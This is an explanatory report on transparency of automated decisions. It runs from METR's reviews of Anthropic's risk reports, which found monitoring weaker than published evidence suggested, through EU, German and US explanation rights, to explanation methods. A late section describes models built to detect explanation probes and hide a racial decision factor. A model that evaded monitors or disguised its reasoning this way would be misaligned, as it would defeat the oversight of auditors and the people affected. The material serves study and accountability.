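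Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. An auditor with access can ask for the logs and find out whether a company monitored its models as it said it would in its published framework.

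Auditors still need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy what works. Independent scientists, who bear the risk without sharing the profits, could join the debate about standards, and everyone could judge the quality of the investigators' work. If Illinois's auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, they may certify compliance even when the framework is poor.

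### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders review its risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) led to several revisions to that report. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI that automates AI research, and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

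Anthropic's next report, published in August, ran to 186 pages and contained admissions that no outsider could have discovered alone. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points to an eleven-month gap, unnoticed by the company at the time, in the classifiers meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, and doing so let critics argue about what had happened instead of speculating.

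METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

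The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These did not change the reviewers' overall verdict, but they led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the published report would have trusted the monitoring too much. This will matter more as models become more capable and the other reason for calling the risk low weakens.

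Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed before publication. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that new terms would let METR's researchers use the company's internal systems much as its own staff do.

Two documents followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its companion, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted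 most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Better access gave METR a firmer basis for its judgment, but the public could see less of the evidence behind it. This need not happen every time. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redactions mostly did not matter to the conclusions. When redactions do matter, readers have to trust the evaluator in roughly the way they once had to trust the company. That is an improvement if the evaluator is independent and competent, but the missing evidence would help readers judge whether it is.

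Outside review has corrected documents and exposed a weak safeguard, but none of this yet shows that it has made Claude less dangerous. It came closest to a direct safety benefit when Anthropic found a break-in while preparing files for METR, because the company could then warn a victim and search for more.

### When disclosure helps the wrong people

Anthropic said it made its November redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this is concern about a dangerous race and how much is ordinary commercial secrecy. SB 53 allows redactions for reasons that include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons permit, and keep the full text for five years.

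Some information helps people who want to do harm. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding the workings of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because the attacker has to work them out first. Security engineers object to relying on secrecy. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, and his successors have added that secrecy also keeps away people who would have found the flaws. Their usual compromise is to release information in stages. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, and the company gets time to repair it before it is published.

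This works well for a fault that the company can fix, but badly when the knowledge itself is dangerous. A new route to a biological weapon is no safer to publish after ninety days. Transformer, which argues strongly for openness, says that such a discovery must reach biosecurity experts and government officials immediately. They can use it to prepare defences, but most of the other people who would read it on a public web page can't.

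For most high-stakes decisions the conflict is milder. Suppose a welfare office uses software to select claims for fraud investigation. If it publishes the exact pattern that triggers an investigation, some fraudsters will avoid it. But the office can publish how often the software flags honest people, and whether it flags some groups more than others, without helping fraudsters avoid detection. It can also show the full rules to an auditor who is bound to secrecy. However, a claimant under investigation may need to know which item in her file triggered it, and the office can't tell her without revealing part of the pattern.

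## What does the law require decision-makers to explain?

A claimant can demand to know which item in her file triggered an investigation of her only if a law gives her that right. In the European Union, that law is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

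Under the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation what data it holds about them and get a copy. Article 15(1)(h) also requires organisations that make automated decisions covered by Article 22 to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

Neither article uses the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the proper safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but are not binding by themselves, so lawyers argued for most of a decade over whether Europeans had a right to an explanation.

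### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They noted that legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but had left it in the recital. The phrase "the logic involved" also occurs in Articles 13 and 14, which cover the notices people get when an organisation obtains their data, usually before there is any decision to explain. If the phrase means the same thing throughout, it can only refer to a general account of how the system works.

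Selbst and Powles (2017) read the same words more generously in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful if it is useful to the person who gets it, and that she needs it to exercise her other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

On the narrow reading, the bank that refuses anyone with fewer than 400 points could send every applicant the same sentence, saying that it considers income, debts and years in the job. On the generous reading, it would have to tell this applicant that her recorded debt share of 40 per cent had lowered her score by 120 points.

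### When is a score itself a decision?

Credit scoring raised a further difficulty because it usually involves two organisations. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to pay and sells the result to banks, shops and phone companies. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how rejected customers were sent back and forth. The bank referred them to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and the bank had made the decision. Both positions had some legal merit. The bank did not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did, had arguably made no decision and so did not have to explain its logic.

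The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap on 7 December 2023, when it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The duty to explain therefore falls on the organisation that calculates the score and has the information. The ruling also brought such scoring under the general ban in Article 22, so PwC Deutschland's *EuGH* (2023) summarised it as allowing scoring only under certain conditions.

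Customers then had to show that the bank had relied on the score, even though they cannot see how a bank makes its decisions. German courts disagreed about how much proof to demand. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Regional Court in Leipzig accepted an abstract risk that a score would be decisive, while higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich wanted specific evidence that it had decided the individual case.

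Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took a strict view in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, as companies may do before letting a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. Two years later he asked the credit bureau for information. The data protection authority and the lower court both sided with him because a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. The bureau objected that it might only "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision about him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the ruling because the lower court had never established that there was a decision, which left the man still without a right to an explanation five years after his request.

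### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice settled the argument about explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information. The bureau went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The bureau had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand how it had reached her score.

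CK had won, but the bureau sent her nothing further. She asked Vienna's city council, which enforces such rulings, to act, and it refused on the ground that the bureau had already complied. So she sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out exactly what the bureau owed her, and it appointed an expert, who thought the minimum was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
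- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the bureau had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value (for instance, if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points)

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The information CK had received was worth checking because it rated her credit standing as very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court worried that the right of access would be useless if a company could send people incorrect information without anyone noticing. It asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" required.

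### What counts as meaningful information?

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Much of the reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles. The information is mainly meant to let a person express her view and contest the decision, which she cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judges also compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for "useful" information and the Romanian for "relevant" information, while the English and German words can mean either easy to understand or valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both useful and easy to understand.

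A company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means that the company cannot describe a different calculation from the one that produced the result. Dun & Bradstreet therefore has to explain why the assessment the phone company acted on differed from the favorable one Dun & Bradstreet had sent to CK.

Sending more material will not necessarily satisfy the duty. The court said that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, so the second item on the expert's list would not have satisfied the duty if the bureau had sent it alone. A company whose model is hard to explain must still find a way to explain it. The invented bank's formula is short, so a letter containing it and her three figures might well be enough, but the same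 kind of letter would be useless for a model with 400 inputs.

The court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The bank could write, for example, that with a debt share of 23 per cent instead of 40, she would have scored 401 and got the loan. Companies will probably like this option because it is short and reveals little of the formula. But the court said only that a national court could find it sufficient, so a company cannot assume that one such sentence always meets the duty. Even when it does, it may not help anyone discover an error.

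The judges added that CK can check whether the bureau holds correct data about her, but under the general right of access rather than Article 15(1)(h). She can therefore get the data and an account of the logic, but no sure way to confirm that the two together produce her score. With everything on the expert's list, she could have recalculated the score herself. After the ruling, she has to trust the bureau's account or persuade a court or authority to check it.

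### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Companies that sell scores regard the way they weight data as their main asset, and this used to matter a lot to courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected SCHUFA's formula as a trade secret in a ruling that came before *I don't know of any other country with such strict data protection*, the University of Oldenburg's interview with law professor Jürgen Taeger. An Austrian statute generally denied people a right of access if it would compromise a business or trade secret.

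The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out a provision like Austria's. Trade secrets deserve protection, but a company cannot use them to refuse all information, and a member state cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance. A company that thinks its answer contains a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person will see.

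This is an improvement, because the company no longer judges its own claim of secrecy, and an outsider sees the material even if the applicant does not. But somebody has to bring the case first. CK won in 2019, and more than five years later she was still in court over a contract for €10 a month. Few people would go on that long, and a company can still gain from a weak claim of secrecy if most applicants give up.

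People can complain to a data protection authority instead of suing, although the complaint may also end in court. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Hesse's data protection authority must use its supervisory powers to make SCHUFA meet its duty to explain a score.

### The SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these requirements to SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the lead case. In October 2023 SCHUFA had sent a man a table of every score it had passed on about him in the previous year, with a rating from "++" to "–" for each type of data. The probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent for enquiries by the same bank, and the letter gave no reason for the difference. He sued to find out how SCHUFA had calculated the figures. A court in Chemnitz dismissed that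 part of his claim, but the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him, among other things, the weighting of the criteria that influenced his score most.

SCHUFA won its appeal. The court quashed the judgments, and Dresden must rehear four cases, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The court's full reasons were much less favourable to the company than the result. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) examines them in detail.

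The claimants lost on one point. SCHUFA has to explain a score only if a company relied on it heavily in a decision that affected the person, and the Dresden court had wrongly treated this as irrelevant. People may therefore have no right to an explanation of SCHUFA's "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information and never sends to anyone else. The Dresden court must now find out whether that is true.

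But the court also made reliance much easier to prove. A claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision about a contract came at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. Hubrig calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. The judges reasoned that a right under EU law has to work in practice, and that none of the three parties involved has all the information. They expressly rejected the stricter approach of six higher regional courts, including Nuremberg and Munich. Under this rule, the Austrian with the mail-order company would still lose unless he could point to a refusal, but he would not have to prove what caused it.

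If a score was decisive, the 2023 letter was inadequate. SCHUFA must explain the criteria it uses for a rating such as "++", how it weighs the types of data, and obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores. It does not have to disclose a complex formula or every step of the calculation, but it cannot refuse to explain by making a general claim that any such explanation would reveal a trade secret.

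A regional court had already issued a specific order about weighting in April 2025. LG Bayreuth (2025) required a company to state, for every item of data behind a woman's scores, what the score would have been without it. If several similar items made no difference individually, the company had to group them and give the score without the whole group. Suppose a bureau takes off 100 points for one or more unpaid bills, and a file lists two. Removing both raises the score by 100 points, but removing only one changes nothing because the other still triggers the deduction. Without the grouping requirement, an item-by-item list would suggest that unpaid bills did not matter.

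The Federal Court of Justice also refused the claimants an explanation of how informative a score is. In its view, the right of access doesn't cover information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. A person can learn how SCHUFA arrived at her score, but the GDPR doesn't entitle her to learn how often scores like hers are wrong, which is the information most relevant to safety.

### Germany's new rules on scoring

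Hubrig objects mainly to the timing. Someone who wants to know how SCHUFA calculates her score has no right to a fuller explanation until she has lost a loan or a flat. In Hubrig's view, this turns citizens' right to question the systems that govern their lives into a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which came into force on 20 November 2026, a month after the judgments, addresses part of this objection. Under the text that the Bundestag's legal committee recommended in April, in the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), anyone who creates such scores must tell the person, on request, which of her data and which criteria they used, what scores they produced and who received them. They must also disclose the weighting of the criteria that influence the score "most strongly", and how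 informative the particular score is. Under this wording, she can ask without waiting for a refusal.

The statute uses the two expressions that the Federal Court of Justice had just found too vague for a court order. The court told the claimants in Dresden to reword their demands for the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and for the score's informative value. A statute can be less precise than a court order, which must specify exactly what the losing party has to do. Still, courts will probably have to decide how many criteria count as the strongest and what a bureau must disclose about a score's reliability.

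Section 37a also prohibits creating or using such scores if they draw on a person's age, sex, name or address, on social media data, or on payments into and out of a bank account. Any other data used must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. The statute exempts scores that meet its conditions from the GDPR's general ban on automated decisions, but lets people contest a decision based on a score and have a human make it instead.

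CK's expert had named her date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. CK spent years trying to learn how the bureau had used them. If Austria had had a rule like section 37a, the bureau could not have used any of the three. The rule would also have protected people who never asked for an explanation.

### New European rights for borrowers

The statute was part of the German law implementing the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that *involves* automated processing of personal data. This is much wider than the GDPR's "solely", so a bank cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve what the software recommends.

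If the consumer asks, the lender must give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance for the decision. She can also express her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Under Article 18(9), a lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer of the rejection without delay, and must mention the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

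When a lender refuses a borrower credit relying on a bureau's score, the lender must now give her an explanation under the directive, and the bureau must give her one under the GDPR if the score was decisive. This should make it harder for either to send her to the other, although a lender that bought only the score may still be unable to tell her much about how it was calculated.

### Does Article 86 of the AI Act already apply?

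Article 86 of the AI Act extends a similar right well beyond credit. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those used in hiring, welfare, life and health insurance, credit and the courts, but not in critical infrastructure. The organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final decision, as often happens in hiring. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will probably matter less for fully automated decisions, which the GDPR covers.

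Whether anyone can use it yet is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the dates. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Omnibus, which simplified and delayed parts of the Act, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August, but the omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set the duties of those who build and use them. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

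Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the omnibus did not postpone, so the most natural reading is that it has applied since 2 August 2026. An employer could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover yet, because Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A rejected candidate could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists. The candidate's argument fits the wording better, but the employer's fits the purpose of the delay, and a court will have to decide between them.

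Even if she is right, she would have trouble using Article 86 this year. The omnibus postponed the Article 26 duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case, and the Article 13 duty of developers to give their customers usable information about a system. She may therefore not know that such a system was involved, and the employer may not know enough about it to answer her. A transitional rule also exempts many systems that were on the market before the cut-off date, unless their makers significantly change the design. And when the Future of Privacy Forum published its timeline, only a limited number of member states had notified the contact point for their supervisory authorities.

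### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. It normally has 30 days to notify her. It cannot simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision, so she does not have to prove that a score was decisive.

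The reasons a lender gives for denying credit can be very short. Regulation B requires only the principal ones, and its official commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system, and they can give different answers. The lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose the invented bank were American and its applicant got 120 points for income, −120 for debt share and 50 for years in the job. People who just passed averaged 140, −90 and 50, so she fell 30 points short on debt and 20 on income. All applicants averaged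 180, −105 and 40, so she fell 15 points short on debt and 60 on income. If the bank gave a single reason, it would be debt under the first method and income under the second. Both letters would be lawful, but only one would direct her to the figure that was wrong.

She can look further if the bank relied on a credit bureau's report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy, and the bureau must investigate if she disputes anything inaccurate in it. She has a good chance of finding the namesake's debt if it is in the report, but the report will look normal if the bank mixed up the two people in its own records. In Europe, the right of access would cover the bank's records too, but she would have to think to ask for them.

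The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on algorithms. In 2022 it wrote that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot state the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the closest item on the regulation's sample form if the real reason was something else, such as where the applicant had shopped. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and its guidance has been hard to rely on since. But the circulars only set out what the bureau thought existing law already required. Regardless of the circulars' status, lenders must still give specific reasons under the statute and Regulation B, and applicants can sue under the statute themselves.

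### Colorado, Britain and the remaining differences

Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but there is no equivalent duty for most refusals by employers or landlords. Colorado's new law on automated decisions reaches beyond credit and requires a plain-language description, though the state's 2026 rulemaking could settle how much detail that description needs. If a sentence such as "software assessed your application" is enough, a rejected tenant will learn less than a rejected borrower who is told the reason was "length of residence".

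Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general restriction on solely automated decisions now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation can make other significant decisions by software alone if it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

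| Law | Who must explain | To whom | What | Right to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The organisation that makes the automated decision, including a credit bureau whose score is decisive | The person concerned, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and contestation |
| German Federal Data Protection Act, section 37a | Whoever creates the score | The person scored, on request | Data, criteria, the strongest weightings, how informative the score is, and its recipients | Contestation and a decision by a human |
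| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The consumer, on request | The assessment, and the logic, risks and effect of the automated processing | Review of the assessment and the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system | The person adversely affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in Article 86 itself |
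| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | The refused applicant, automatically or on request | The specific principal reasons | No right to reconsideration, though other law lets her dispute errors in a credit report |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | The business using the technology | The consumer, after an adverse outcome | A plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role | Human review |
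| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The organisation making a significant, solely automated decision | The person concerned | Information about the decision | Representations, human intervention and contestation |

Under the American rule, even people who don't ask for an explanation receive one, but it is only a few words long and they have no right to have the lender reconsider. The European rules offer a fuller explanation and a chance to contest the decision, though mostly to people who know they can demand them. None of these laws gives people enough information to recalculate a complex score themselves, so they depend on the organisation to describe its own system correctly.

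## How are explanations of single decisions produced, and can they be trusted?

An organisation can produce an explanation in two ways. If its model is simple enough, staff can read the reasons directly from it, as anyone can with the invented bank's formula. If the model is a neural network, or hundreds of decision trees with averaged results, they need a second program that probes the model from outside and summarises its behaviour in one person's case. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation because it comes after the decision. In both cases, the aim is a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what produced the output.

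The invented bank is a good test of the methods because anyone can check their answers against its formula, 300 + 4 × income − 3 × debt share + 10 × years in job. The applicant has an income of 30, a debt share of 40 and 5 years in her job, so she scores 350 and needs 400.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes explaining a decision by showing the smallest change to the person's data that would have led to a different one. Software searches for this change and reports it, without the company having to reveal the model.

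The applicant is 50 points short. She would get the loan with 12,500 euros more income (50 ÷ 4), a debt share about 16.7 percentage points lower (50 ÷ 3), or five more years in the job (50 ÷ 10). She would also get it with a combination of 5,000 euros more income, a debt share 5 percentage points lower and another 18 months in the job, which would add 20 + 15 + 15 points. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) also describes "semi-factual" explanations, which identify changes that would have made no difference. With four more years in the job, for example, she would have scored 390 and still been refused.

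To pick the closest of these, the software has to compare euros, percentages and years. Suppose it treats 1,000 euros, one percentage point and one year as equal steps, and measures distance in a straight line. The closest successful applicant then has 1,600 euros more income, 1.2 points less debt and four more years in the job. Now suppose the bank records the debt share as 0.40 instead of 40, and adjusts the formula so that every score stays the same. The closest successful applicant now has a debt share 16.6 points lower and almost exactly the same income and years in the job. Changing the unit has changed the bank's advice from waiting four years to paying off debts.

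### LIME and Shapley values

The other main family of methods produces feature attributions, which list how much each item of a person's data pushed the result up or down. One such method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation. The bank's formula is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover 4, −3 and 10. For a more complicated model, the weights roughly approximate how the result responds to small changes in the applicant's data, and they can change with how widely the software spreads the copies.

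Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them in a method called SHAP, now the most widely used of these tools for data in tables. The calculation compares the applicant with a baseline, here an average applicant with an income of 40, a debt share of 25 per cent and 6 years in the job, who scores 300 + 160 − 75 + 60 = 445. Replacing the average income with hers takes off 40 points, replacing the debt share takes off 45, and replacing the years takes off 10. Together these account for the 95 points between the average applicant's 445 and her 350.

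With this formula the order of the replacements doesn't matter, but with most models it does. Suppose the bank takes a further 30 points off anyone with an income below 35 and a debt share above 30. Whichever of the two figures the software replaces second triggers the deduction and gets all the blame. The Shapley value averages over every possible order, so income and debt get 15 points each, for totals of −55 and −60. In general, the value for item *j* is

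φⱼ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here *d* is the number of items, *S* is a set of items already replaced, and *v(S)* is the score after those replacements. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *j*, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly those items come before *j*. In practice SHAP usually averages over many people instead of using a single average applicant.

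### Several true accounts of one refusal

For the bank's original formula, the three methods give these answers:

| Method | Income | Debt share | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: the change that would have got her the loan | 12,500 euros more | 16.7 points less | 5 more |
| LIME: the effect of one more unit on her score | +4 per 1,000 euros | −3 per percentage point | +10 per year |
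| Shapley value: her score compared with the average applicant's | −40 | −45 | −10 |

Every figure in the table is correct, but they support different explanations of the refusal. Years in the job has the largest weight per unit and the smallest Shapley value. Debt has the largest Shapley value, but if the applicant lowered her debt share to the average, she would regain all 45 points, reach a score of 395 and still be refused the loan.

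The bank decides which of these to send. If half the debt in her file belongs to someone with the same name, a letter about debt gives her some reason to check that figure, while a letter about her years in the job draws her attention elsewhere. A bank that wants few complaints can therefore choose the second letter without writing anything false. It can also choose the comparison group, and in the American example that choice was enough to change the main reason from debt to income.

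### Disagreement and manipulation

Nobody has a short formula for a complex model to check explanations against, and different methods tend to give widely different explanations of the same decision. Krishna and colleagues (2024) called this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Some of the disagreement is harmless because the methods answer different questions, but even one method can be unstable. Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined this instability in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*.

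Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that disagreement between explanations matters more when the person choosing one would prefer that nobody challenged the decision. A developer looking for faults in her own model can try several methods and has no reason to fool herself. But a bank explaining a refusal can choose the method, the settings and the comparison group, and there is no single correct explanation against which the applicant could check its answer. A court or regulator could limit this freedom by prescribing the calculation, as the court in Bayreuth did when it ordered a company to recalculate a woman's scores leaving out each item of data in turn.

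A dishonest developer can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial people, made by altering or mixing real data. Some of the mixtures are absurd, such as a 22-year-old with twenty years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that detected such inputs. The models used a trait such as race to decide about real people but a harmless factor for artificial ones, and the explanations reported the harmless factor. A year later, Slack and others showed that developers could manipulate counterfactual explanations as well.

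Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey research on this problem, known as fairwashing. They argue that the risk is inherent in all post-hoc explanations, and that such explanations can never certify that a model reasons fairly. Fairwashing may not require deliberate deception. Sharma and colleagues (2024) described a subtler method, "X-hacking", in which a developer searches among possible models for one whose explanations look harmless. An auditor who saw only the chosen model and its explanations would find little to object to.

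### How much can an honest explanation tell someone?

The most important recent result comes from *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026), which examines how much a person can safely conclude from an explanation that nobody has tampered with.

The analysis starts with every model the applicant thinks the bank might be using. The refusal rules out the models that would have given her a different score, leaving a set called F_predict. The explanation rules out more, leaving F_explain. The explanation counts as informative if, for some random sample of other people, the models in F_explain can produce fewer combinations of results than those in F_predict. Otherwise, she has learned nothing reliable from it about how the bank would treat other people, or how it would treat her if her data were slightly different.

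For complex models, most explanations fail this test. SHAP values are provably uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its results for inputs that share at least one figure with hers. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate each of a thousand other applicants in a tiny region and give them any results without changing her SHAP values. More explanations don't help, however many she collects. But if she knows the tree has only a few levels, the same SHAP values become informative.

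Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. An applicant who learns that 42,500 euros would have been enough will assume that 43,000 would be too, and with the bank's formula she is right. But Günther and colleagues show a model made of many decision trees in which the decision flips back a small step away from the counterfactual, so someone who followed the advice and slightly overshot could be refused again. The nearest possible counterfactual is always informative, because every case closer to the applicant's must get the same result she did. But the programs in use take shortcuts in their search, so they cannot guarantee that they have found it.

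Rules can avoid the problem. An "anchor" is a rule together with the share of cases in which it holds. The bank could write that it refuses everyone with an income below 42,500 euros, a debt share of at least 40 per cent and no more than five years in the job. This rule holds without exception, so she learns something definite about other applicants. But if the model is a decision tree that can be of any depth, a rule that holds in 99 per cent of cases is uninformative, because nobody knows which cases are the exceptions.

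The test is strict because it allows for models that no sensible bank would build and counts only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. The theorems therefore don't show that the typical SHAP value misleads people, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for finding bugs or exploring data. For a refused applicant, though, the bank would have to add to the explanation, for example with a guarantee about how the model behaves for people with similar data.

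### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2019) argued more radically, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that organisations should use readable models from the start. A post-hoc explanation has to be simpler than the model to be useful, so it must misdescribe the model for some people, and the recipient can't tell whether she is one of them. A readable model, such as a short points table or a shallow decision tree, is its own explanation.

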